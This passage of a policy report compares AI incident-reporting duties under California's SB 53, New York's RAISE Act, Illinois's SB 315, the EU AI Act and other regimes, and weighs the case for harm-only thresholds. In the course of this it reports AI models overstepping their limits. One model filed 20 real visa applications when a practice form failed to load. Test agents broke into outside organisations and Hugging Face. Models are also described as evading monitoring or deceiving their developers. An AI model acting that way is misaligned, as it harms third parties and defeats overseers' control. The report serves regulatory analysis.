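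The summaries can cover hazards that no incident report would. If a developer finds that an unreleased model could evade monitoring but has not done so, there may be no critical safety incident to report, but the developer could include the finding in its next summary. However, a developer that makes such a finding the day after it files a summary might not tell Cal OES for another three months.

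SB 53 also prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. This limits how far a company can reassure people about a danger it has found but not disclosed, though it does not require the company to disclose the danger.

### Penalties

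A large frontier developer that fails to report an incident faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. Only the Attorney General can sue for it. For a company above the $500 million revenue line, the maximum for one violation is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. The penalty is therefore unlikely to outweigh the commercial cost of admitting to a serious incident, although the bad publicity from being caught concealing one might.

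A frontier developer with lower revenue has the same duty to report incidents, but SB 53 sets no penalty if it fails to. A new laboratory with wealthy investors and few customers could be in this position. SB 53 adds to existing law, so every developer's other legal duties still apply. A company that reports an incident on time can still face a negligence claim for failing to warn the people at risk.

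### How New York and Illinois differ

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) and Illinois's SB 315 use essentially the same definition of a critical safety incident as California, according to Fischer and Presta. The main difference is the reporting deadline, which is 72 hours in New York and Illinois and 15 days in California.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law in December 2025, having already agreed on changes with the legislature. She objected that the law's obligations were broad and not specific enough. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. They bring the law into line with California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and give the state's Department of Financial Services broad rulemaking and enforcement powers. The 72-hour deadline is still one of the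 clearest differences from California's law, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act as amended | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Start of 2027 |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| State body in charge | Cal OES receives reports; the Attorney General enforces | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Unconfirmed |

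In New York, reports will probably go to the new office. Fischer and Presta do not name a recipient for Illinois, so developers should check SB 315 itself.

Suppose a developer covered by all three laws discovers a critical safety incident at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027. If every deadline runs from discovery, its reports to New York and Illinois are due by 9 a.m. on Thursday 4 March, and its report to California by 16 March. In practice, such a company will have to plan to meet the 72-hour deadline in all three states.

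AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three laws, argues that mandatory transparency is the right place to start because AI changes too quickly for detailed rules to keep up. The reporting laws may change soon. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises state recommendations that include wider incident reporting.

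### What the White House has demanded

The federal government's demand for incident reports followed a failed test at Anthropic. According to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026), a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy did not load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications, one in May 2026 and 19 in August. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic reported the episode to the government in October.

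According to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026), the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that developers must disclose incidents immediately and move quickly to remedy any harm. The task force described this as a national security obligation, not a voluntary step, but specified no penalties or means of enforcement.

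On 15 October the task force held its first formal meeting and adopted its charter. Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that this began a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. The period ends on 12 February 2027. The task force asked Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to design a system for developers to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and similar problems. Its leaders said they would not tolerate late notification. But the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

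On 16 October the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents during AI training, jointly with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cyber-defence agency, CISA.

The task force's demand does not by itself create a legal duty, which would need a basis such as a statute, a regulation issued under a statute, or a term in a government contract. Seven weeks after the task force made its demand, Fischer and Presta still found no federal law that clearly required reports. Several leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had signed a White House accord in September that commits them to controls and audits, but President Trump called it only "morally binding". Federal rules for particular industries, such as those on medical devices, can still apply to products that contain AI.

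By mid-November the administration appeared to be offering an incentive instead. The task force advised federal agencies to limit companies' regulatory liability for 12 months to encourage voluntary reports, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item on the website of Emergent, a software company. If that account is right, the administration was itself treating reports as voluntary. Federal leniency would not stop California's Attorney General from seeking a penalty or an injured person from suing.

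Developers still have practical reasons to do what the task force asks. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes government approval before release as, in effect, the administration's current approach to advanced models. A company that conceals an incident from officials risks losing the goodwill it will soon need for its next release.

### Whether federal law could displace the state laws

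No federal rule currently overrides, or "preempts", the three states' reporting duties, but Congress could pass a statute that does. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it or that it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body.

California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard instead, and it complies with SB 53's reporting rules for as long as it does so. If it fails to meet the federal standard after making that declaration, it breaches SB 53. Guidance is eligible even if federal law doesn't require anyone to follow it, so voluntary federal guidance could become enforceable in California against developers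 that choose this option.

Congress has considered broader preemption. A bipartisan draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). By December, proposals had moved away from preemption. Hashim and colleagues count three serious frontier AI bills: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would preempt stronger state laws.

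Congress has not passed any of the three bills. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, so even if it became law in January 2027, the state reporting duties would operate without them until mid-2028.

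## What European law and other countries require

The European Union's AI Act gives developers two disclosure duties. The first covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and developers will send most reports under it to national regulators. The second covers the most capable general-purpose models, whose developers report to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises them. The second duty has applied since 2 August 2025. The first has no practical effect yet, because in July 2026 the EU postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, and they will now apply from December 2027 at the earliest.

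The Act also counts a company as a developer if it has someone else build a system and then sells it under its own name.

### Which harms count as serious

High-risk systems fall into two groups. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, including biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and law enforcement. Annex I lists product-safety laws, and an AI system can be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product those laws regulate, such as a lift or a toy.

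Developers of these systems must report "serious incidents". Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of four harms:

- someone's death, or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption to the running of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal duties that protect fundamental rights
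- serious harm to property or the environment

Each of these is a harm that has already happened, so a near miss does not qualify. But a single injury can be enough, whereas California's harm-based categories require loss of control, interference with model weights or mass casualties.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains how the Commission would interpret these terms. The Act required the Commission to issue guidance by 2 August 2025. The Commission published the draft on 26 September and invited comments until 7 November, according to its *AI Act* (2025) consultation notice. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, still lists the guidance as a draft on its page *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, which takes account of the July 2026 changes, so companies should treat the details as provisional.

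Under the draft, an AI system leads to a harm if the harm would not, or probably would not, have happened without the system's failure. The link can be indirect, so the failure still counts if a person's decision comes between it and the harm. In one of the Commission's examples, a system analyses a medical image incorrectly, and a physician relies on the analysis and makes the wrong diagnosis, which harms the patient.

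The draft excludes harm from unexpected user errors but includes harm from reasonably foreseeable misuse. Developers and regulators could easily disagree about which applies. If the physician never looked at the scan, for example, the developer might call that an unexpected error, while a regulator might call it foreseeable misuse.

In this example, the developer would probably not have to report the injury under the AI Act. If an AI system is a medical device or a safety component of one, Article 73 requires its developer to report only breaches of fundamental rights. Software that analyses medical images is usually a medical device, so the patient's injury would fall under the EU's separate rules for those devices.

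The draft also suggests how serious each harm must be. Serious harm to health includes any condition that puts someone in hospital or keeps them there longer, and psychological illness that prevents normal daily life. For property, the damage must make the item unusable for its purpose, and the loss should exceed 5% of the purchase price. For a €30,000 machine that minimum is €1,500, far below the $1 billion in California's definition of catastrophic risk.

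The thresholds for infrastructure and fundamental rights are much higher. A disruption to infrastructure must be irreversible, for example because it destroys records that nobody can restore or disables a substation that would take years to replace. A blackout that engineers fully repair within a day would not meet this threshold, though it would qualify on a different ground if somebody died. Breaches of fundamental rights must significantly interfere with those rights "on a large scale". Wrongly refusing one person a loan would probably not be enough, but a credit-scoring system that rejects everyone who lives in certain neighbourhoods would qualify.

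### Deadlines for high-risk systems

Developers report to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale, in the country where the incident happened. The text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* combines two time limits. The developer must report immediately once it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It must also report within a fixed number of days of becoming aware of the incident, even if it is still investigating:

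- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or for a "widespread infringement", which is broadly a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests in several member states
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for any other serious incident

Suppose that in 2029 an AI safety component in a lift fails and a passenger goes to hospital. The developer hears about the accident on 1 March, and on 4 March it learns from its logs that the component probably caused it. The developer must report on 4 March, even though the 15-day limit runs until 16 March. If the passenger had died, the developer would have had to report as soon as it suspected that the component was the cause, and by 11 March at the latest.

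The first report can be incomplete. Under the Commission's draft, a developer that still cannot tell after two days whether a disruption to infrastructure is irreversible should submit an initial report anyway.

After reporting, the developer must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later examination of the causes. The draft counts software updates to the components involved as such alterations, so a developer must notify the regulator first even when it wants to patch a dangerous fault quickly. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures.

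Under Article 73, developers that already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws need to report only breaches of fundamental rights. This exemption could be wide, as the Commission's draft applies it to AI used in electricity, gas, water and road traffic. It does so because the EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, already requires organisations in those sectors to report significant incidents. NIS2 also requires faster reporting, with a first warning due within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report a month after that.

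That reading may leave a gap. NIS2's duty may fall on a power company but not on the company that supplied its AI system, and Article 73 exempts only developers that have an equivalent duty themselves. If the final guidance exempts the whole sector, a supplier might not have to report that its system permanently disabled a substation. Under another passage of the draft, however, a developer should treat an irreversible disruption as a serious incident if the developer learns that a customer has reported the disruption under NIS2 and that the developer's system caused it.

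### What deployers must do

Deployers of high-risk systems have their own duties, which begin before anyone is harmed. Article 26(5), reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 26*, distinguishes a suspected risk from an identified serious incident.

| What the deployer knows | Whom it must tell | How quickly | Must it suspend use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights | The developer or distributor, and the market surveillance authority | Without undue delay | Yes |
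| It has identified a serious incident | First the developer, then the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authority | Immediately | Not stated separately |

A deployer that identifies a serious incident would usually also have to suspend the system, because the incident gives it reason to think that normal use is risky. An exception would be an incident that happened only because staff ignored the instructions.

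Under the Commission's draft, "immediately" means within 24 hours. A deployer that cannot reach the developer takes over the developer's duties under Article 73, including the deadlines. The draft treats a developer as unreachable if it has not replied within 24 hours. A small employer using recruitment software from a company that has gone out of business could therefore have to report, investigate and correct a fault in a product it did not build.

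Article 26(5) does not require police and other law-enforcement deployers to hand over sensitive operational data. Financial institutions can meet the general duty to monitor a system by following the governance rules in financial services law.

### When the high-risk duties start

The EU postponed most of its high-risk rules because technical standards were late and many countries had not set up their regulators in time. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before those rules were due to apply. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products listed in Annex I. The Commission had proposed to start the rules once standards were ready, but according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been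 published* (2026), the Parliament and the member states insisted on fixed dates.

The delay clearly covers deployers, because Article 26 is in the part of the Act that the Omnibus postponed. It is less clear whether the delay covers Article 73, the duty to report serious incidents. The amended Article 113 postpones only Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, and Article 73 is in Chapter IX, which has applied since 2 August 2026. On paper, then, Article 73 is in force. artificialintelligenceact.eu still lists August 2026 as its start date, but Latvijas Banka lists the 2027 and 2028 dates.

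Latvijas Banka's dates better describe the practical position. Article 73 applies only to developers of high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems, in Section 1 of Chapter III, do not apply yet. The amended Article 111(2) also exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the new dates from everything in the Act except its prohibitions, unless their design later changes significantly. A developer whose recruitment software rejects thousands of women in 2026 therefore has no duty to report it under Article 73, though laws against discrimination still apply.

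If a developer launches a system in November 2027 and never changes its design significantly, the system may still be exempt from Article 73 when an incident occurs in 2032. New copies of the same model share the exemption. Systems intended for public authorities are the main exception, since their developers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030.

The Omnibus also amended Article 75 so that the AI Office, rather than a national authority, will receive reports about two kinds of high-risk system. The first kind runs on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group. It excludes AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the courts, and some systems that police, border authorities and financial institutions provide. The second kind is part of a very large online platform or search engine.

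If OpenAI sold a recruitment tool that used its own model, it would report a serious incident to the AI Office. A start-up that built a similar tool on OpenAI's model would have the same deadlines but report to a national authority. An independent employer using OpenAI's tool would remain under national supervision, so two regulators might receive reports of the same incident. The AI Office must also pass the developer's information to the authority in the country where the developer or its legal representative is based.

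The Omnibus removed machinery from Article 73 and requires the Commission to add equivalent rules, including incident reporting, to the EU's machinery law by 2 August 2028.

### General-purpose models with systemic risk

The duty to report is already in force for the most capable general-purpose models. Article 55 applies to models with "systemic risk". The Act defines this as a risk specific to the most advanced capabilities that could significantly affect the EU market and spread widely through the products that use the model. Their developers must track and document relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures, and report it "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

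The Act sets no specific deadline for these reports. It also defines a serious incident only for AI systems, although Article 55 covers models. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice supplies the missing detail. Until the EU publishes a formal standard, Article 55 lets developers rely on such a code to demonstrate compliance (activeMind.legal, *Article 55*). A developer that does not sign the Code must still report promptly and show in some other way that it did.

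act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a law firm's summary, sets out the Code's deadlines for the first report. They closely follow those in Article 73, with one important addition.

| Event | High-risk systems (Article 73) | General-purpose models (Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | No separate category | 5 days |
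| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or breach of fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days |

The Code requires developers to report deaths and infrastructure failures when they reasonably suspect that their model was involved, rather than waiting for proof.

The five-day rule makes the European regime much stricter than California's on stolen models, since California does not require developers to report a theft alone. Suppose a developer learns on 1 March 2027 that a thief has copied the weights of its most capable model. Under the Code, it must send a first report by 6 March, an update every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. If it resolves the incident on 1 June, the final report is due by 31 July.

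The Code also asks for more information. The first report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved, the evidence, the developer's response and any action it recommends to the authorities. Developers can say if they do not yet know something. The final report adds a root cause analysis and any related patterns the developer has found since release, such as data on near misses. The regulator can therefore learn of near misses as background to a serious incident, but the Code does not treat them as incidents in their own right. Developers must keep the records for at least five years.

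act legal notes that the Commission does not regard a report as an admission of wrongdoing, but doubts whether this will hold in practice. A detailed analysis of the cause could be useful to a regulator considering a fine, or to an injured person's lawyer if a court ordered the developer to hand it over.

### The Commission's inquiries and the research exemption

The Commission has begun to ask how these rules apply to agents that escape from tests. By mid-October 2026, it had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, 2026). According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

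Developers face larger maximum fines in Europe than in California. The Next Web reported in August that the Commission could now fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum would be €300 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover the escapes at all because it exempts research, The Next Web reported. Article 2(8), reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* (2026), excludes research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service. The Act mainly regulates products, and the exemption lets laboratories experiment with what they have not yet released. A cybersecurity test of an unreleased model fits the exemption well, even if the test goes wrong.

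The argument is weaker for models already on sale, because a developer cannot easily claim that it was testing a released model before putting it on the market. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face involved more than one model, only one of which was unreleased. A developer might still say that the whole exercise was research for a future product, and the wording does not settle how to treat a test that uses both released and unreleased models.

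Article 2(8) also excludes testing in real-world conditions from the exemption. The agents broke into real systems, but this exclusion may not defeat the lawyers' argument, because the Act uses the phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory and neither company intended its agents to leave the test environment. A regulator could answer that the exemption should depend on where the agents acted. If it depended on intention, the developer with the worst containment would receive the same exemption as the most careful one.

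A separate exemption in Article 2(6) covers systems and models that exist solely for scientific research, but a company preparing a commercial product would struggle to qualify for it. Other EU laws still apply during exempt research. If an agent accessed personal data, for instance, the organisation holding the data might have to report a breach under the GDPR.

Even if the Act applies, the Commission would have to show that the escapes were serious incidents. Nobody is known to have died or been injured, and it is unclear whether an intrusion that leaves no lasting damage seriously harms property. A company that has signed the Code would find it harder to argue that the escapes were not serious incidents, because the Code's five-day category includes cyberattacks. If the research exemption applies, European law will have a gap that California's does not, because California's law covers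 incidents that arise from a developer's internal use of a model.

### Other countries

Few other governments have imposed comparable duties on the companies that build general-purpose models. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers twenty jurisdictions that host no developer at the technical frontier, including the EU but not the United States or China. It records each jurisdiction's provisions on assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting certain uses and reporting serious incidents, and notes where a provision is confirmed to be absent.

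Sixteen of the twenty had rules or policies in at least three of the four areas, but only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. The rest were in documents such as guidance and national strategies, so a country that appears to have an incident-reporting system may have published only a recommendation.

Schwab and colleagues found that binding reporting duties usually come from older laws written for other purposes. These duties fall on deployers, online platforms and regulated firms such as banks. For example, a bank might have to tell its financial regulator about a failure in an AI system under general rules on computer failures, while the developer of the underlying model would not have to report anything. The regulator would learn that the bank's service had failed, but perhaps not that the same fault affected hospitals and schools. Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most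 demanding duties on developers in the sample, although legislators may still change them.

A second survey, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), found a similar pattern in a different sample. It assessed 24 countries using information public by the end of August 2026. Fewer than 30% of them (at most seven) had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The survey measured countries' preparedness, not whether their rules were legally binding, so even fewer may have an enforceable duty.

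Countries without such a duty may not benefit from Europe's. Schwab and colleagues discuss an argument that developers can sell the same model everywhere while preparing EU-required documents only for Europe. Incident reports are especially easy to limit to Europe because a developer can file one with the AI Office without changing its model or telling any other government.

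## The case for reporting only serious harm that has happened

One view is that AI companies should have to disclose only serious harm that has already happened. A company would have to report once its AI system had killed or badly injured somebody, or caused severe damage. No general AI law would require it to report near misses or hazards, though it could do so voluntarily or under the rules of a particular industry. The trade associations closest to this view have mostly argued for it by objecting to particular reporting triggers in individual bills. Legislators in California and New York have given them much of what they asked for.

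### How two states raised the threshold

An early version of SB 53 required much broader reporting than the final law. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a July hearing, lists four kinds of critical safety incident, only two of which require harm. By August the bill had a fifth, which appears in the Business Software Alliance's *Senate Bill 53* (2025), a letter opposing the bill. The committee's September analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), records that legislators then narrowed the bill in response to its opponents, partly by requiring actual harm for some kinds of incident.

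| Trigger | July and August 2025 | As enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Interference with model weights | Any unauthorised access, alteration or copying | Only if death or bodily injury results |
| Loss of control | Death, injury or damage to property | Death or bodily injury only |
| Deception of the developer | Any deception that undermines its controls, outside a test designed to elicit it | Must also demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk |
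| Reaching a danger threshold for the first time | Reportable in the August version | Removed |

Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening of California's law to lobbying by the technology industry. New York took a similar course. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that the RAISE Act originally required a report within 72 hours of any event that demonstrably increased the risk of "critical harm". The bill defined this as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Governor Hochul then proposed replacing the text with a near copy of California's SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025).

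The industry was divided. Anthropic supported SB 53, while the Business Software Alliance, whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, opposed it.

### Clarity

A company has to know what counts as reportable before it can train its staff to report it. The Business Software Alliance complained that SB 53's definitions gave developers no measurable threshold. It also could not tell whether the reporting period would start when a company first suspected an incident, reasonably believed one had occurred or confirmed it. The Chamber of Progress, another trade association, warned that companies might face investigations over what a model could enable rather than what it had done. Harm that has happened is easier to recognise, because engineers will usually agree on whether somebody is in hospital, while they may argue for weeks about whether a model that switched off a log was evading oversight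 or malfunctioning.

However, a harm threshold still requires someone to decide how serious the harm was and whether the AI system caused it. The EU's reporting duty for high-risk systems applies only to actual harm, yet DLA Piper's *European Commission seeks feedback on draft guidance on serious AI incidents* (2025) reports broad industry criticism of the duty's vague and undefined terms. Some harmless events are also easier to identify than harmful ones. Records can often show whether an agent logged in to another company's server, but a court may take years to decide whether a chatbot's advice contributed to a death. Clarity is therefore a reason to use triggers that name concrete events, including some that involve no harm.

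Encode, an advocacy group that backed the RAISE Act, responded to the complaint about vagueness by pointing out that other areas of law already use standards such as "unreasonable risk". The reporting rule in US consumer product law uses that phrase.

Companies also objected to the deadline. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and TechNet argued jointly that a developer might not know all the facts within 15 days. They wanted time to investigate and at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty. The Business Software Alliance added that staff would be filling in forms when they should be fixing the problem. The Assembly committee answered that developers could amend a report later. Requiring reports only after harm would not make the investigation quicker, because tracing an injury to a model can take longer than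 establishing that the model escaped a test.

### Too many reports

A regulator that receives too many reports may miss important ones. The Business Software Alliance gave the example of an employee who briefly gains access to a model's weights through a clerical error and changes nothing. The developer would have had to report this under the bill's August wording.

Suppose, for illustration, that ten developers each report 300 attempts a month by their models to get around a control, and that a reviewer needs two hours to assess each one. The regulator would need 6,000 hours a month to review the 3,000 reports, or about 40 full-time staff. A smaller office would have to skim, and could leave a report of a real escape unread among thousands of trivial ones.

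But a legislature can exclude trivial reports without requiring harm. In a case like the clerical error, California's data breach law exempts an employee's good-faith access to personal data for the employer's purposes, provided the employee does not misuse the data. Legislators could have written a similar exception for model weights. By requiring death or injury instead, they excluded both the clerical error and the theft of a company's most capable model. A regulator can also collect reports of minor events monthly and require prompt reports only for the rest.

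There is also no sign that California is getting too many reports, since nobody had publicly confirmed any report under SB 53 by early December 2026. This is weak evidence about how many reports a broader duty would bring, because the current threshold is so high, but it does mean the state has room to lower the threshold and see how many reports come in.

### The effect on testing

The most persuasive argument for a harm threshold, at least for dangerous capabilities, is that requiring developers to report test results can discourage testing. Under the trigger that SB 53 contained in August 2025, a developer would have had to report when a model first reached a danger threshold in the developer's own safety protocol. A company that tested thoroughly and set cautious thresholds would have had to report first, while a competitor that barely tested would have had nothing to report. The easiest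 way to avoid a report would have been to test less or set higher thresholds, and either would have left everyone less safe. A rule that covers only actual harm avoids this problem because a test result alone never triggers a report.

The same reasoning is weaker when a test goes wrong and affects outsiders. The organisations that Anthropic's models broke into had a stake in those tests that they would not have had in an ordinary one. A harm threshold can also discourage a company from looking for harm. Anthropic found the intrusions by searching its own records, and a company that wanted to avoid reporting harm could choose not to search.

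Legislators can protect testing without limiting reports to harm that has happened. They can require a minimum amount of testing, so that a company gains nothing by avoiding tests, or exempt behaviour that a test deliberately provokes, as SB 53 does for deception. In its letter supporting SB 53, which the Assembly committee reproduced, Anthropic argued that without a legal requirement, competition might give developers growing reasons to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes.

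### Sensitive details

A report about a dangerous model may explain how to misuse it. The California Chamber of Commerce's coalition compared the publication requirements in an early version of SB 53 to a bank posting its camera positions and guard routines online. Even after legislators made the summaries of internal risk assessments confidential, the coalition warned that criminals or foreign governments might steal them from the state.

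Most of this concerns how reports are published and stored rather than the threshold for reporting. A state can keep reports confidential, as California does, and ask for less technical detail. A harm threshold would reduce the number of reports in a government database, but the remaining ones would include reports of successful attacks, which are the most useful to a thief.

### Small firms and open models

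Eight organisations and the policy analyst Neil Chilson argued in the R Street Institute's *Opposing Assembly Bill A. 6453 / S. 6953 (RAISE Act)* (2025) that the bill would most burden new developers without the resources for complex compliance work, in a state with more than 2,000 AI start-ups. They mainly objected to audits, testing requirements and liability, and their letter does not discuss incident reports. A short report after a rare event costs much less than an annual audit.

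The state laws already exclude almost all small firms. Secure AI Project, a co-sponsor of SB 53, noted that only companies spending hundreds of millions of dollars or more on training would reach the computing threshold. By comparison, a harm threshold is a poor way to protect start-ups, because it also relaxes the duty for the largest developers.

Some opponents thought the laws exempted too many small developers. The California Chamber of Commerce's coalition argued in a letter that SB 53 should regulate risky models whatever the size of the company, and cited the Chinese developer DeepSeek as a small firm with a powerful model. CCIA signed both that letter and the one about New York's start-ups. The two positions are compatible if the aim is a light duty on every risky model, but anyone who holds both cannot object to a reporting rule merely because it applies to small firms.

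Anyone can download and alter an open model. The AI Alliance (2025), which represents open-source developers, argued that they cannot foresee or prevent what other people do with their models, and that a reporting bureaucracy would distract from existing work on risk. The Californian coalition likewise called it infeasible for a developer to report incidents in systems that other companies control.

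This is a good reason not to hold the original developer responsible for every later version of its model, but it doesn't justify requiring reports only after harm has occurred. Developers can report thefts, escapes and failed controls inside their own systems, even though they often cannot see harm that happens outside them.

### Waiting for better evidence

These practical objections assume that the burden of proof falls on those who want disclosure. The signatories of the New York letter called the RAISE Act premature because its supporters had not shown that its benefits would exceed its costs. The Californian coalition wanted the law to concentrate on "marginal risk", meaning danger beyond what people already accept from older technology such as search engines. On this view, a speculative scenario does not justify a demand for information in the way that a death or a destroyed building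 does.

But reports are one of the main ways to obtain the missing evidence. For that reason, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models (2025), an expert group convened by Governor Newsom, recommended compulsory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, also favoured combining compulsory and voluntary reporting. Supporters of a harm threshold could accept a version in which companies must report serious harm and may report anything else. However, companies could then choose not to report near misses, including those that would embarrass them most.

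### What existing safety law covers

Opponents of new duties often add that governments should enforce the laws they already have. The New York letter preferred this, along with rules aimed at specific misuse. In the United States, companies already have to report many failures of products that contain AI. The table lists four of the main federal rules.

| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline |
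|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer Product Safety Act, section 15(b) | Manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers | Information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, poses an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death, or breaks certain safety rules | 24 hours |
| Medical device reporting | Manufacturers and importers; hospitals have narrower duties | A device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or (for manufacturers and importers) has malfunctioned in a way likely to do so if it happened again | Usually 30 days for manufacturers; 5 working days in urgent cases |
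| Federal order on automated vehicle crashes, as amended in June 2025 | Manufacturers and operators | A crash with the automated system in use at the time or within the previous 30 seconds, if it meets certain severity criteria | 5 days for the more serious crashes; monthly for some minor ones |
| Bank regulators' computer incident rule | Banks | A computer security incident that has seriously disrupted, or is reasonably likely to disrupt, important operations | 36 hours after the bank determines that it has occurred |

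The consumer product rule can require a report before anyone is injured. Suppose the maker of an AI-controlled lawnmower finds that it sometimes fails to detect a small child, though no child has been hurt. If the maker is unsure whether the fault is reportable, it may investigate, normally for no more than ten working days. Once it has information that reasonably supports the conclusion that the mower poses an unreasonable risk of serious injury, it must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours.

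The medical device rules give hospitals, which see the harm, a narrower reporting duty than manufacturers, which understand the device. Hospitals must report deaths to the Food and Drug Administration and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer, within ten working days. They do not have to report malfunctions that hurt nobody, but manufacturers must do so if a repeat would be likely to cause death or serious injury. An AI law could likewise require deployers to report harm, and developers to report both harm and dangerous failures.

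The vehicle order comes closest to a harm threshold because it requires a crash, but a crash that deploys an airbag must be reported within five days even if no one is injured. A separate regulation requires a vehicle manufacturer to notify the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration within five working days of determining that a vehicle has a safety defect, whether or not it has crashed. The bank rule requires some actual harm to a computer system or its data, but a bank must report before its customers lose service if serious disruption is reasonably likely.

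These rules are a precedent against requiring AI companies to report only harm, since legislators and regulators in established industries chose to require reports of many dangers before they caused harm. Supporters of a harm threshold can reply that a malfunction is easier to define for an infusion pump, which has a specification, than for a general-purpose model, which can attempt almost anything. That is a fair objection to reporting every odd output, but it does not apply when an agent leaves its test environment, because the developer knows where the agent was supposed to stay.

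The four rules also leave out most of the events that prompted the current debate:

- the intrusions by Anthropic's models into three organisations, and the attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face
- the 20 visa applications that an Anthropic model filed on a real government website
- the theft of a frontier model's weights from its developer
- a model that deceives its developer, or that turns out to be able to help someone make a biological weapon
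- in most cases, harmful advice from a general chatbot

The last of these depends partly on definitions. A chatbot is generally a medical device only if its developer intends it for a medical purpose, and it is doubtful whether a service on a website is an "article" under consumer product law. If a cyberattack hit a bank, the bank might have to report the disruption, but the same rule would not require the developer whose model caused it to report anything.

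Relying on each industry's reporting rules can also hide a common cause. If one model fails in a hospital device, a car and a bank, three agencies may each receive one report and treat it as an isolated fault. Adding a general AI reporting duty, however, can lead to duplicate reports. DLA Piper notes that a European company using AI in an energy grid could have to notify separate authorities under the AI Act, NIS2 and a directive on the resilience of critical services. Governments can reduce this duplication by accepting one report for several purposes, while still requiring reports of events that no industry rule covers.

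### The free speech objection

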